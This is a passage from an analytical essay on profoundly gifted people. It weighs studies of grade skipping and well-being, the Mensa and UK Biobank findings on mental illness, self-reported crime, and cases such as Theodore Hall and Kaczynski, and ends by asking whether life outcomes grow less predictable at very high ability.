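Her main remedy was the special class, which gave very bright children classmates who were like them in both age and ability. In 1922 she helped to set up two such classes for seven- to nine-year-olds at a public school in Manhattan, and in 1936 she tried again at the city's Speyer School. The Speyer children got through the ordinary curriculum in about half the day and spent the rest on French, biography and projects about the history of everyday things such as food and transport.

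Hollingworth also favoured acceleration, in which students move through school faster than usual by skipping grades, taking advanced courses or entering university early. According to the Davidson Institute, the profoundly gifted children she studied did better at school and had much happier social lives if they had joined special classes or moved ahead, especially by three years or more. She studied so few children that one or two cases could have produced this pattern.

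### Sixty Australian children

Miraca Gross, an Australian education researcher, followed a larger group of 60 young Australians with IQs of 160 or more for twenty years (*Exceptionally Gifted Children*, 2006). Schools moved 17 of them ahead by at least three years, five by two years and five by one year. The other 33 stayed with their age group throughout.

Most of the children who had moved ahead in school by two years or more took research degrees at leading universities, entered professional careers and were very satisfied with their lives. Those who had moved ahead by one year or not at all tended to choose less demanding university courses and were less satisfied. Several of them did not finish high school or university.

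The groups differed just as sharply in their friendships. All 17 who had moved ahead by three years or more had formed close and lasting friendships, and those who had been isolated said this ended after their first grade skip. Many of the children whose schools kept them with their age group still found it hard to make friends as adults. Gross recommended a first skip in the early years of school, before other children had begun to reject the gifted child.

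The differences are striking, but schools chose which children moved ahead, and teachers will naturally pick those who are keen, mature and easy to get along with. Such children might have made friends and finished doctorates anyway. The group was also small. Even if none of the 17 had serious trouble with friendships, the true rate among such children could be as high as one in six. Gross was also a committed advocate of moving such children ahead. *A Nation Deceived*, which she wrote with Colangelo and Assouline, accuses schools of holding back America's brightest students. Her participants probably knew her views when they told her how their lives had gone.

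### Terence Tao's timetable

The best-known Australian example is the mathematician Terence Tao, whose schooling Gross described in the 1980s. Tao grew up in Adelaide, where his parents first sent him to school at three and a half. They found he could do the work but was not ready to spend the day in a classroom, and took him out after a few weeks. He started again at five at a local state school, where teachers let him join different year groups for different subjects.

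At seven, Terence Tao studied mathematics at a nearby high school and spent the rest of the day at primary school. At eight he moved to the high school, where he took mathematics and physics with much older pupils and subjects such as English with younger ones. That year he scored 760 on the mathematical part of the SAT, above the average for SMPY's high-math group, who took it at twelve. He began university mathematics at nine but became a full-time student only in his early teens. He graduated at sixteen, earned a Princeton doctorate in 1996 and won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2006.

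No single grade would have suited Tao, because his mathematics was far ahead of his essay writing. Moving him up one subject at a time let each class match his level, and it kept each step small and easy to undo, as the false start at three and a half had been. Sidis, by contrast, had gone straight into full-time study at Harvard at eleven. Tao's case shows that a state school and a cooperative university could arrange such a timetable without special legislation or a special school. The timetable may not have made the difference to his career, since a child who scores 760 at eight might have become a great mathematician by several routes.

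### How SMPY placed its students

Julian Stanley used the same principle in SMPY. He wanted to find out what a student already knew, teach only what was missing and move on. Students who scored above the average for high-school seniors could attend residential summer programmes, where they worked quickly alongside others of similar ability. SMPY's researchers now use the term "appropriate developmental placement" for any arrangement like this that fits the level and pace of teaching to the student.

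Almost all of the 320 profoundly gifted people had taken some such route. Lubinski and colleagues asked them about it at 23 and found that 95 per cent had used at least one form of acceleration:

| Form of acceleration | Share who used it (%) |
|---|---|
| Advanced classes in particular subjects | 82 |
| Examinations for college credit | 82 |
| College courses while at high school | 57 |
| Skipping a grade | 49 |
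| Special courses | 44 |
| Tutors or mentors | 25 |
| Entering college early | 19 |

Seventy-one per cent were satisfied with how much they had been accelerated, and most of the others would have liked more. The group thought acceleration had helped their academic progress, their acceptance of their own abilities and their relations with adults and intellectual equals. On average, they thought it had made no difference to their social lives or to how they got along with people their own age.

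These opinions are some evidence that accelerated children don't generally grow up to regret it. They are weaker evidence that acceleration helped, because people can't know how their lives would have gone without it and tend to approve of choices they have made. Only about 16 of the 320 had used no acceleration, too few to serve as a comparison group.

### Grade skippers and their matches

Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2012), in *When Less Is More*, looked for a comparison group in SMPY's wider records. They began with 3,467 people in the top 1 per cent in mathematics and proceeded as follows:

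1. They identified the people who had skipped at least one grade after taking the SAT at about twelve or thirteen.
2. They used everyone's earlier questionnaires to estimate a propensity score, which is the probability that a child with a given background would skip. The background included test scores, academic interests, class standing, parents' education and occupations, number of siblings and birth order.
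3. They paired each skipper with one or two people of the same sex who had a similar propensity score, had skipped the same number of grades before the test, and had skipped none since.
4. They searched surveys and public databases for the degrees, publications and patents of the resulting 363 skippers and 657 controls.

| Outcome | Grade skippers (%) | Controls, as published (%) | Controls, reweighted (%) |
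|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate, including medicine and law | 32.0 | 20.1 | 21.4 |
| PhD in a STEM field | 16.3 | 7.9 | 9.6 |
| STEM publication | 20.9 | 13.4 | 14.3 |
| Patent | 8.5 | 5.2 | 5.6 |

The last column reweights the figures so that skippers and controls have the same mix of groups. The researchers used two controls for each skipper in SMPY's first two groups but only one in the profoundly gifted group, so the controls as a whole were slightly less able. The published 7.9 per cent also looks too low, since the results for the separate groups imply 8.8. After these corrections, the skippers were still about one and a half times as likely as the controls to have a doctorate.

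Among the profoundly gifted, 46 per cent of the skippers and 34 per cent of the controls had doctorates. With only 68 people in each group, a gap of that size could easily be chance. The controls had also had only slightly less acceleration than the skippers. They had each used about three other forms of it, one fewer than the skippers, and some had skipped grades before the test.

The benefit in science appeared only among men. Male grade skippers were about twice as likely as male controls to earn a STEM PhD (22.4 per cent against 11.5), while the women's rates were almost the same (3.4 against 3.9). Female skippers took law degrees a little more often than their controls. However, there were only 117 female skippers, and the 3.4 per cent with STEM PhDs was just four women.

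In the 1940s, the American psychologist Sidney Pressey argued that skipping grades might help because scientists do much of their best work when young, so a student who finishes training early has more good years left for research. Skippers who earned STEM PhDs did so at a median age of 26.2, compared with 27.8 for controls, and their first STEM publications came a year and a half sooner. In SMPY's oldest group, published skippers also had more citations than published controls by about age fifty. The profoundly gifted group showed no such difference at about 42. The advantage may take decades to build up, or the profoundly gifted controls may have saved as much time in other ways.

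### What matching can and cannot remove

Matching makes it unlikely that the skippers did better merely because they had higher scores, better-educated parents or a greater liking for mathematics. It cannot account for differences that nobody recorded, such as how hard a child would work at a dull task or how often the parents were prepared to visit the headteacher. Skippers probably did differ in these ways, because a child usually skips a grade only if someone asks, the school agrees and the child is willing. The people most likely to succeed may therefore also have been the most likely to skip.

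Park and colleagues calculated that if such a hidden factor strongly affected success, it would need to raise the odds of skipping a grade by only 11 to 34 per cent, depending on the outcome, for their results to lose statistical significance. They call their findings "highly suggestive" and accept that hidden differences might explain all of them.

Explaining the entire gap would usually take a larger difference, though. Suppose that 40 per cent of unusually driven children earn doctorates and 15 per cent of other children do. If skipping had no effect, drive alone could produce the gap between 32.0 and 21.4 per cent only if about 68 per cent of the skippers and 26 per cent of the controls were unusually driven. That is a large difference for children already similar in class standing, interests and family background. Differences in drive, parental persistence and school support might together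 explain the gap. More probably, skipping helped the men somewhat, but by less than the full gap in the table.

Studies of income leave the same doubt. Russell Warne compared the incomes of grade skippers and other people in several datasets. Utah Valley University's *UVU Studies Show Grade Skippers May Earn More As Adults* reports that in modern samples the skippers earned more at most ages, but not between their mid-twenties and mid-thirties. Among Terman's subjects, the difference faded in later middle age. Warne could not explain the timing, and he warned that the higher incomes might be due to differences in motivation rather than to skipping itself.

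Whatever caused the gap in doctorates, grade skipping would explain only about 1.4 per cent of the variance in who earned one, in a group with equal numbers of skippers and non-skippers.

### Well-being at fifty

Parents and teachers often worry less about a child's career than about the child's happiness. Bernstein, Lubinski and Benbow (2020), in *Academic Acceleration in Gifted Youth and Fruitless Concerns Regarding Psychological Well-Being*, followed 1,636 SMPY participants for about 35 years, including 220 of the profoundly gifted. They measured acceleration by the participants' age on leaving high school and by a score:

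acceleration = advanced placement courses + college courses + 4 × grades skipped

A student with three advanced placement courses, two college courses and one skipped grade would score 9. Each course counted as 1 point and the skipped grade as 4, a weight the researchers chose based on their judgement of how drastic a skip is. At age fifty, the participants answered questionnaires on life satisfaction, positive feelings, negative feelings, self-evaluation and flourishing, which covers relationships and a sense of purpose. The five sets of answers correlated strongly enough for the researchers to combine them into one measure of well-being.

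Well-being had a correlation of −0.06 with the acceleration score and 0.03 with age at leaving high school, so participants who were accelerated more tended to have very slightly lower well-being. The first correlation is statistically significant but small. Someone whose acceleration was one standard deviation above average would be expected to score only 0.06 standard deviations below average on well-being. A second study, of 478 of the elite science graduate students, found no relationship. Well-being was above the national average in both samples.

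If schools accelerated the more stable and sociable children, those children's advantages could hide some harm from acceleration. *Acceleration and well-being at age 50 in the top 1%* reduces this worry by accounting for ability, family status and motivation at thirteen. It reports no sign of harm, and any differences favoured those who had accelerated. Shorter studies are consistent with this. *Parents' Experiences with Grade-Based Acceleration* describes a review of 25 studies in which accelerated students consistently learned more than equally able students who had not accelerated, while the social and emotional effects were mixed and mostly small.

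The study also included only 220 of the 501 profoundly gifted people SMPY had recruited, and unhappy people may have been less likely to answer surveys at both eighteen and fifty. Still, to overturn the result, acceleration would have to have made people both very unhappy and much less likely to respond. A few children may well have suffered from a bad placement, since rare cases barely affect an average.

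This near-zero correlation may be compatible with Gross's finding that people who had moved far ahead were much more satisfied. Most of SMPY's profoundly gifted participants had some advanced classes and a chance to meet similar children, whereas 33 of the Australians Gross studied had not moved ahead even one grade. Some acceleration may make people much happier than none, with further acceleration adding little. The SMPY participants who had the least acceleration were mostly in the top 1 per cent, not the top 1 in 10,000, so their contentment does not establish how an extremely gifted child would fare in an ordinary class.

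### In their own words

Noreen et al. (2025) analysed what SMPY's participants had written about their schooling. When members of the first two groups were about 33, SMPY's researchers had asked them about a proposal to stop grouping pupils by ability. Eighty per cent opposed it and 12 per cent supported it. Many wrote about boredom, and some remembered hiding how much they knew. Their answers are good evidence of what bright pupils dislike, but they don't show how grouping affects everyone else in the school.

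The researchers also had 241 of the profoundly gifted, at age 23, and 695 elite science graduate students answer two more neutral questions, about what they had liked most and least in high school. Without being prompted to discuss acceleration, about 44 per cent of the profoundly gifted mentioned something related to suitable placement, and 18 per cent complained of lacking it. One woman wrote of her school, "They wanted me to be smart, but not too smart." Its advanced classes bored her, and it resisted her attempts to move further ahead.

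Only 2 or 3 per cent of people in the two samples named a drawback of acceleration, such as finding it harder to fit in. However, the 44 per cent is a generous count of support, because the researchers included remarks about inspiring teachers, like-minded friends and the mathematics team. Noreen et al. write that no more research is needed to confirm that acceleration is good practice. Park and colleagues drew a much more cautious conclusion from the matched comparison.

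By fifty, some of these people had become leaders in their fields, and others had ordinary careers or were raising children full-time. The future leaders had been no more likely than the others to write about wanting harder work at school.

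## Mental health, offending and breaches of trust

The long-term studies of gifted people mostly counted degrees, patents and jobs. A forecaster would also want to know about mental illness, crime and breaches of trust, which popular stories often link with genius. These outcomes could be rarer among very intelligent people than among other people, more common, or about as common but harder to predict.

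### Health and success

Terman tracked his subjects' health as well as their careers. By the 1940s his staff judged about four in five of them to be well adjusted, and fewer had died than life tables would predict. The staff were not neutral, so the death count is more reliable than their judgments of adjustment. The psychologist Howard Friedman and his colleagues later collected the group's death certificates and found that conscientious children had tended to live longer, and that children of divorced parents had tended to die younger. Nearly all of the subjects had IQs above 140, so a high IQ alone could not have distinguished those who lived longer from those who died younger.

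Terman also found that more intelligent people were more satisfied with their lives. *Are gifted adolescents more satisfied with their lives than their non-gifted peers?* reviews later studies of children and adolescents, most of which found almost no relationship between intelligence and life satisfaction, with coefficients such as −0.08 and 0.04.

Sigmund Freud described patients who fell ill just after getting what they had long wanted, and called them "wrecked by success". *Wrecked by Success* (Kell, McCabe and colleagues, 2022) tested a broader version of this idea on 1,826 SMPY participants in middle age. The study compared people who had exceptionally successful careers with others of the same sex and similar ability. Kell explained in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that "exceptionally successful" meant an income in the top quarter of the group. The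 top earners were at least as healthy as the others, physically and mentally, and usually healthier. The study found the same among 496 of the elite science graduate students.

This is good evidence against the idea that success usually ruins people. But illness can also reduce income, so healthy people would be over-represented in the top quarter even if success did some harm. Everyone in the study was gifted or had entered an elite graduate programme, so it could not show whether such people are healthier than the rest of the population.

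### Why surveys of Mensa find more illness

Two large studies tried to answer that question for people in about the top 2 per cent and came to opposite conclusions. Karpinski, Kinase Kolb and colleagues (2018), in *High intelligence*, surveyed 3,715 members of American Mensa, a society for people who have scored in the top 2 per cent on an IQ test. They suspected that very intelligent people react more strongly to their surroundings, and that the resulting stress causes both mental illness and immune disorders. Fries, Baudson and colleagues (2022), in *Bright, but allergic and neurotic*, repeated the survey with 615 Mensa members in five European countries. Both teams compared the members' diagnoses with published rates for the general population:

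| Diagnosed condition | American Mensa (%) | US population (%) | European Mensa (%) | European population (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 25.8 | 6.7 | 17.1 | 3.9 |
| Generalised anxiety | 17.8 | 3.1 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| Asthma | 15.4 | 7.4 | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| Environmental allergies | 33.2 | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.8 |
| Autoimmune disease | 14.7 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 5.3 |

The European survey confirmed the high rates of depression and anxiety but not the physical half of the theory.

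*High intelligence is not associated with a greater propensity for mental health disorders* (Williams, Peyre and colleagues, 2022) used data from the UK Biobank, a medical research project with about 500,000 volunteers who joined between the ages of 40 and 69. The study compared 16,137 volunteers who scored more than two standard deviations above the British average on short reasoning tests with 236,273 who scored in the broad middle. No mental disorder was significantly more common among the high scorers, and they had about 30% lower odds of generalised anxiety and of post-traumatic stress disorder. They did have slightly more allergies overall and nearly twice the odds of being short-sighted.

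The two studies required about the same level of intelligence, so their results most likely conflict because people came to be in them in different ways. As Williams and colleagues point out, children often take IQ tests because a parent or teacher has noticed a problem. Adults may take one because they feel different from other people, and may join a society because they are lonely. Only about 1 in 100 Americans who could qualify for Mensa belong to it. Of the 20,000 members who had agreed to take part in research, at most a quarter responded to the survey, and people with a relevant illness had more reason to respond.

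Modest differences in who joins Mensa and who answers a questionnaire can combine to produce a large difference in the results. Suppose that 9.5 per cent of people have a mood disorder, whatever their IQ. If those people are 1.9 times as likely as others to join Mensa, and 1.9 times as likely to answer the questionnaire once they have joined, about 27 per cent of the respondents will have a mood disorder. Karpinski and colleagues found 26.8 per cent, so selection of this size could explain their result even if intelligence had no effect on mood disorders. Nobody knows the true ratios for joining and answering, but these are not extreme.

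The comparison rates are also a problem. The American figure of 9.5 per cent is the share of people who had a mood disorder within a single year, while about 21 per cent have one at some point in their lives. The questionnaire asked about current conditions, but a member who had been treated for depression ten years earlier might well have reported it. In the European survey, 11 per cent of members reported diagnosed back pain, compared with 46 per cent of the general population. High intelligence is unlikely to prevent three-quarters of all back pain, so the two figures probably measure different things, and the same could be true of the figures for depression.

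*High Cognitive Ability and Mental Health* reports worse psychological adjustment among adolescents who had been labelled gifted, but equal or better adjustment among those who simply scored in the top 2.5 per cent on a test. The label may do harm, or troubled children may be more likely to receive it.

### Illness among Norwegian conscripts

Volunteers for the UK Biobank are healthier than most Britons, so the best evidence comes from a study that did not depend on volunteers. Norway gave reasoning tests to nearly all young men at about eighteen. *Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders* (Nordmo, Sunde and colleagues, 2025) linked the scores of 272,351 of these men to the diagnoses their doctors recorded when they were between 36 and 40. A mental disorder had been diagnosed in 30 per cent of men in the lowest of nine ability bands and 10 per cent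 of men in the highest, which contained roughly the top 4 per cent of scorers. The relationship was weaker when brothers were compared but did not disappear, so family background cannot explain all of it. Able men may be less willing to see a doctor about such problems, which would exaggerate the difference.

Diagnoses were easier to predict among the ablest men. The uncertainty about whether a man would have one was 0.88 bits in the lowest ability band and 0.47 in the highest. But ability explained only about 2 per cent of the variance in who had a diagnosis, so a test score would have been little help in identifying the men who became ill.

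Bipolar disorder may be an exception. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents* describes two long-term studies, from New Zealand and Sweden, in which able people had a higher risk of the disorder, although one of the studies counted anyone with an IQ above 115 as able. Nordmo and colleagues found almost no relationship between intelligence and bipolar disorder, and the UK Biobank had too few cases for a reliable answer.

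None of these studies provides much evidence about the profoundly gifted. Assuming scores follow a bell curve, only about 27 of the Norwegians and perhaps 70 of the high scorers in the UK Biobank would be in the top 1 in 10,000. Even if illness were twice as common at that level, the averages would barely change. The most relevant evidence is SMPY's finding that its accelerated participants, who included 220 of the profoundly gifted, had above-average well-being at age fifty.

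### Crimes that very intelligent people admit to

Criminologists have usually found that crime falls as IQ rises. *Self-Reported Violent Offending Among Subjects with Genius-Level IQ Scores* (Oleson and Chappell, 2012) puts the average IQ of offenders about 8 points below that of the population. If offenders' scores follow a bell curve centred on 92, with the usual spread, a person with an IQ of 130 is about 30% as likely as the average person to be an offender.

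James Oleson, a criminologist at the University of Auckland, suspected that such figures missed clever offenders. In *Criminal Genius* (2016), he describes asking 465 people with an average IQ of 148.7 whether they had ever committed any of 72 offences, from abusing privileges at work to homicide. They came from a society for people in the top 1 in 1,000, elite universities, and British and American prisons. The 756 people in his control group had an average IQ of 115.4.

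According to Quartz, the high-IQ group reported higher rates for 50 of the 72 offences and fewer convictions for each offence. Oleson and Chappell found that the group reported more offences and arrests than the controls for eight violent crimes, but fewer convictions. White-collar crime, which here includes copying copyrighted material, was also more common at higher IQs. Oleson's trend line rises from about 53 per cent of people at an IQ of 100 to about 79 per cent at 190.

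Several features of the study could have produced these results without any effect of intelligence:

- The high-IQ group included prisoners and the control group did not. Some differences remained without the prisoners, including more reported homicide among the men.
- Oleson surveyed the high-IQ group by post in 1997 and the controls in 2004, so the two groups may have differed in how freely they answered.
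- Other high-IQ societies had refused to take part, as Marvelli (2017), in a review of *Criminal Genius*, notes. The members who did reply may have been unusually interested in crime, or in shocking a criminologist.
- Oleson had to estimate some IQs from education or occupation.
- Nobody checked the confessions. One man claimed more than a dozen unsolved murders, and in a group of 465 a single such claim, true or false, greatly raises the average number of killings.

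Oleson's results conflict with the population studies less than they seem to. His controls were well above average, so he compared very able people with fairly able ones, while the usual 8-point gap depends heavily on people with low scores. According to Marvelli, Oleson suggests that offending might be high at both ends of the IQ scale. The two kinds of study also measure different things, because most population studies count people the police caught.

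Differences in detection would have to be large to explain the whole pattern, however. If people with an IQ of 130 offended as often as everyone else, the police would have to miss seven in ten of the offenders they would normally catch. That is possible for tax fraud but less likely for assault. Oleson's study is reasonable evidence that some very intelligent people commit serious crimes and escape punishment, but it cannot show how many do.

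### Theodore Hall at Los Alamos

Some of the most harmful acts require a position of trust, and exceptional ability can earn a person such a position very young. In early 1944, Theodore Hall joined Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico that was building the atomic bomb. He was eighteen and finishing a physics degree at Harvard. He worked on experiments for the plutonium bomb, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium until it detonates.

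That October, Hall went to New York on leave. With help from Saville Sax, a friend from Harvard, he found a Soviet contact and handed over a report on the laboratory. He later passed details of the bomb's design through couriers. Soviet intelligence was already receiving similar information from Klaus Fuchs, an older physicist at Los Alamos, so it is hard to say how much difference Hall made.

The laboratory knew that Hall was an excellent physicist, but it could know little about how he behaved when people trusted him, because he was too young to have much of a record. His politics offered a clue, since a Soviet cable from November 1944 apparently describes him as a former member of the Young Communist League. But left-wing sympathies were common among young scientists, and the Soviet Union was then an American ally. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, had cleared Robert Oppenheimer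 to direct Los Alamos despite his many communist friends and relatives.

Los Alamos had fences, badges, security officers and censors who read the mail, but these did little to stop a trusted employee who could learn about the bomb at work and then travel to New York on leave. Groves also wanted to limit scientists to the information they needed for their own tasks, but Oppenheimer persuaded him to allow open discussion inside the laboratory because it would speed up the work. American codebreakers identified Hall from the cable around 1950. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but he admitted nothing, and prosecutors could not use the cable in court without revealing that the United States had broken the code. He was never charged, and the public learned of the cables only in 1995.

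Hall later wrote that he had feared what the United States might do if it alone had atomic weapons, especially if a depression followed the war. He was not short of money, and nobody was blackmailing him. Groves had expected Soviet spying from the start, but it was much harder to predict that Hall in particular would become a spy.

A rough calculation shows how hard it is to identify spies in advance. Historians have identified four Soviet spies at Los Alamos, all with communist sympathies. If 4,000 people had useful access and 5 per cent of the loyal ones had similar sympathies, a rule against hiring sympathisers would have kept out all four spies and about 200 loyal employees, probably including Oppenheimer, so only about 2 per cent of the people excluded would have been spies.

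Intelligence would have been an even worse guide to who would spy. Roy Glauber, another eighteen-year-old physics student from Harvard, joined Los Alamos at about the same time as Hall. As far as anyone knows, he kept its secrets, and he won a Nobel Prize in 2005. David Greenglass, one of the other spies, was a machinist with no reputation for brilliance.

### Why famous cases give no rate

Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", is probably the best-known prodigy who did great harm. He scored 167 on an IQ test at school, entered Harvard at sixteen and became a mathematics professor at Berkeley. He resigned in 1969 and later moved to a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 his bombs killed three people and injured 23. When a psychiatrist assessed him for the court in 1998, his IQ was 136, which is very high but far from the top 1 in 10,000.

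His case is compatible with profoundly gifted people being much less violent than average. It feels like evidence of danger partly because it is so well known. About 3.5 million Americans were born in a typical year between 1930 and 1980, so the top 1 in 10,000 people born in those years numbered about 17,500. In the late twentieth century, the United States typically had about 20,000 homicides a year, or roughly one for every 175 births. At that rate, those 17,500 people would have committed about 100 killings over their lives. Even if they killed only a tenth as often as other Americans, they would have committed about ten.

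The follow-up studies are too small to settle the matter. SMPY and Duke together tracked 579 profoundly gifted people. Even if none had ever killed anyone, the true rate among such people could be as high as 1 in 190, close to the rate for Americans in general. The rate of betrayals like Hall's can't be calculated, because nobody has counted how many equally gifted people held secrets and kept them.

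No study could be large enough to measure rarer harms. If 1 person in 10,000 does something catastrophic, researchers would need to follow roughly 100,000 profoundly gifted people to learn whether this group is twice as likely to do it, but the United States has only about 34,000.

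## Whether outcomes become less predictable as intelligence rises

Whether very able people earn a doctorate is harder to predict than it is for the general population, but whether they earn a bachelor's degree is easier to predict. Guessing that a randomly chosen American will never earn a doctorate is right about 98 times in 100, while the same guess about a child who scores in the top 1 in 10,000 is right only about 56 times in 100. Roughly a quarter of Americans in their late twenties had a bachelor's degree in the mid-1990s, so guessing "no" for everybody was right about three times in four. Among SMPY's profoundly gifted participants, 93 per cent had one by 23, so guessing "yes" for all of them was right far more often.

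### Doctorates, patents and bachelor's degrees

Kell and Wai (2019), in *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, list the same achievements for three SMPY groups of increasing ability. The table adds the entropy of each outcome in bits:

| Outcome | Population | Top 1% | Top 0.5% | Top 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 2% (0.14) | 24% (0.80) | 31% (0.90) | 44% (0.99) |
| At least one patent | 1% (0.08) | 5% (0.30) | 13% (0.55) | 15% (0.61) |
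| At least one peer-reviewed publication | Under 2% (under 0.14) | 21% (0.75) | 32% (0.91) | 24% (0.80) |
| At least one National Science Foundation grant | Under 2% (under 0.14) | 2.3% (0.16) | 3.8% (0.23) | 6% (0.33) |

Uncertainty mostly rises with ability. The exception is publications, where uncertainty is lower for the most select group than for the top 0.5 per cent. That group had less time to publish, because its members were about 38 when researchers counted their publications, patents and grants, while the other two groups were about 53 and 48. The population figure for doctorates may leave out law and medical degrees, but adding them would only raise it to around 3 per cent, or 0.19 bits of uncertainty.

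For bachelor's degrees, the entropy falls from 0.81 bits in the population to 0.37 among the profoundly gifted. The difference from research grants is partly arithmetic, because a yes-or-no outcome is most uncertain when half of people attain it. Far fewer than half of even the most able people receive research grants, while more than half earn bachelor's degrees at ability levels well below the top 1 in 10,000.

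In Terman's generation, uncertainty about whether someone would graduate from college rose with intelligence and then fell. About 9 per cent of Californians of that generation graduated (0.43 bits of uncertainty), compared with 70 per cent of the men in Terman's study (0.88 bits) and 85 per cent of the 47 men with childhood IQs of 170 or more (0.61 bits). Two generations later, ordinary Americans had become the hardest to predict because so many more of them went to college.

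### Which jobs get their own category

Direction is harder to compare, because the answer depends on how finely a researcher sorts people's jobs. Terman's men were more predictable than other Californian men across six broad occupational levels, at 1.9 bits against 2.4. A different sorting reverses the result. Put everyone outside the professions into one category and divide the professions into law, medicine, engineering and so on. The total uncertainty is then:

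entropy of whether a man enters a profession + share who do × entropy of which profession

For Terman's men this is 0.99 + 0.454 × 3.1, or about 2.4 bits. If other Californian professionals were spread across the professions in the same way, the figure for Californian men is 0.32 + 0.057 × 3.1, or about 0.5 bits. By this measure, which distinguishes a lawyer from a physicist but not a farmhand from a welder, the occupations of Terman's men are nearly five times as uncertain as those of Californian men. The belief that gifted people's lives vary widely may come largely from drawing finer distinctions among prestigious jobs than among other jobs.

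A fairer comparison keeps the categories fixed and varies only the abilities. In that comparison, the fields of study of SMPY's high-flat men were only slightly less predictable than those of its high-math men. No comparison is possible for people's particular decisions or ideas, because none of these long-term studies tried to forecast them.

### A model in which nobody becomes more variable

A rise in entropy might suggest that very intelligent people vary more in some deeper way, but it can occur without any such change. Suppose that ability correlates at 0.5 with educational achievement, and that everything else that matters, from health to luck, varies just as much among the brightest people as among everyone else. Each degree is then a bar at a certain height on the scale of achievement. The bar for a bachelor's degree stands 0.67 standard deviations above the population average, which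 a quarter of people clear. The bar for a doctorate stands at 2.05, which 2 per cent clear. For someone whose ability is *a* standard deviations above average,

chance of clearing a bar at height t = Φ((0.5a − t) ÷ 0.87)

Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x, and 0.87 is the spread in achievement among people of equal ability. Averaging over everyone in each group gives:

| | Everyone | Top 1% | Top 1 in 10,000 |
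|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share with a doctorate | 2% | 21% | 47% |
| Entropy of a doctorate (bits) | 0.14 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Expected share with a bachelor's degree | 25% | 77% | 93% |
| Entropy of a bachelor's degree (bits) | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Variance in achievement explained by ability | 25% | 3% | 2% |
| Typical error of a forecast that uses ability (standard deviations) | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

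The actual shares with doctorates were 24 and 44 per cent, and 93 per cent of the profoundly gifted had bachelor's degrees. The fit is surprisingly good for such a crude model, which uses a round number for the correlation. The model shows that the entropy figures need no special explanation, although the fit doesn't prove the model right, since family background and special schooling also helped these children. The doctorate becomes harder to predict because the level it requires is near the middle of the range that very able people reach, and the bachelor's degree becomes easier to predict because it requires far less than most of them can achieve.

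### Why correlations fade at the top

In the same model, ability explains 25 per cent of the variance in outcomes across the population, but only 2 per cent among the top 1 in 10,000. The whole drop comes from range restriction, because people in the top group differ so little in ability. Forecasts are exactly as accurate for them as for the whole population.

The same goes for the 3 per cent that childhood IQ explained among Terman's men, whose lives need not have been more chaotic than other people's. Kell and Wai give the example of professional basketball players, among whom the correlation between height and performance is trivial and sometimes negative, although hardly anyone doubts that height helps a person turn professional.

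Like Lubinski and Benbow, they want studies to include people with both very high ability and very high achievement. In their own attempt, they used university attendance as a rough measure of ability. About 43 per cent of American billionaires had attended a university whose average test scores were in roughly the top 1 per cent, compared with 34 per cent of Americans worth at least $30 million. The figures were 41 per cent for senators and 21 per cent for members of the House of Representatives. This is weak evidence about ability, because famous universities also supply contacts and reputation, and admit some students for their parents' money. But it illustrates how combining groups can hide a pattern, since a researcher who studied members of Congress as one group would get 24 per cent and miss the gap between the two chambers.

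### Looking for a real increase in spread

If the spread of outcomes really grew with ability, two people with the same measured ability, family background and interests would tend to differ more in their outcomes when their ability was very high than when it was average. In the model, the typical forecasting error would then rise above 0.87 towards the right of the table.

The shares with bachelor's degrees and doctorates allow a rough check of how much profoundly gifted people vary in education. In the population, the threshold for a doctorate is 1.38 standard deviations above the threshold for a bachelor's degree. Among the profoundly gifted, 93 per cent have bachelor's degrees and 44 per cent have doctorates, which puts the same thresholds 1.63 of their own standard deviations apart. Their spread in educational achievement is therefore about 1.38 ÷ 1.63, or 0.85 of the population's, almost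 the same as the 0.87 that the model assumes for people of equal ability. Using the 52 per cent with doctorates in the survey at age 33 instead gives 0.97. Neither figure suggests that profoundly gifted people vary much more in education than ordinary people do. The check treats education as a single scale with a bell-shaped distribution, and it can't be applied to art or wealth.

A proper study would measure the same predictors and outcomes at several levels of ability, with follow-ups at the same age. The childhood test would need a ceiling high enough to separate the levels, and at least some outcomes would have to be amounts, such as income or years of education. The researchers would fit a predictive model at each level, apply it to people whose data were not used to fit it, and compare the size of the errors. Comparing the variance explained would be misleading, because range restriction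 lowers it at the highest levels.

SMPY comes close to having such data. In Kell and Wai's comparison, its least select group has 1,383 people and its most select has 320. If an outcome follows a bell curve, those groups are large enough to detect a spread about 10 per cent wider in the most select group. Detecting the same difference in outcomes that a few people dominate, such as research grants, would take far larger samples.

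The comparison also depends on whether the spread of incomes is measured in dollars or percentages. Suppose people in one group typically earn $50,000 and people in another typically earn $150,000, and half of each group earn within 30 per cent of the typical figure. The second group's incomes are three times as spread out in dollars but equally spread out in percentages. Percentages are a better guide to how hard a person's income was to predict.

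Outcomes might truly become less predictable as intelligence rises if mental tests correlate less strongly among able people than among others. The British psychologist Charles Spearman suggested this in the 1920s, and psychologists call the idea the law of diminishing returns. If it is true, a very high overall score gives less information about which particular talents a person has, which would make the person's field harder to guess.

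Selecting children for one extreme score would produce lopsided scores like those in SMPY even if Spearman were wrong that abilities correlate less strongly at high levels. If mathematical and verbal ability correlate at 0.7 at every level, children in the top 1 in 10,000 on one will average 1.2 standard deviations lower on the other, and about 73 per cent of them will still be in the top 1 per cent on their weaker ability. In SMPY's sample, 94 per cent were, whereas a weaker correlation at high levels would make the figure lower than 73 per cent. This is only weak evidence against Spearman's idea, however, because the talent searches had already excluded many lopsided children by requiring high marks on routine school tests.

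### Ordinary lives as a benchmark

The Fragile Families Challenge, run by Salganik and colleagues, remains the best benchmark for how predictable ordinary lives are. Its best teams explained about 20 per cent of the variance for two outcomes and 5 per cent for the other four. Ability tilt explained about 11 per cent of the variance in whether SMPY's profoundly gifted participants took a first degree in mathematics or physical science, and three abilities together explained 18 per cent of the variance between four kinds of creative work. On the face of it, the fields gifted people choose are about as predictable as ordinary teenagers' school grades.

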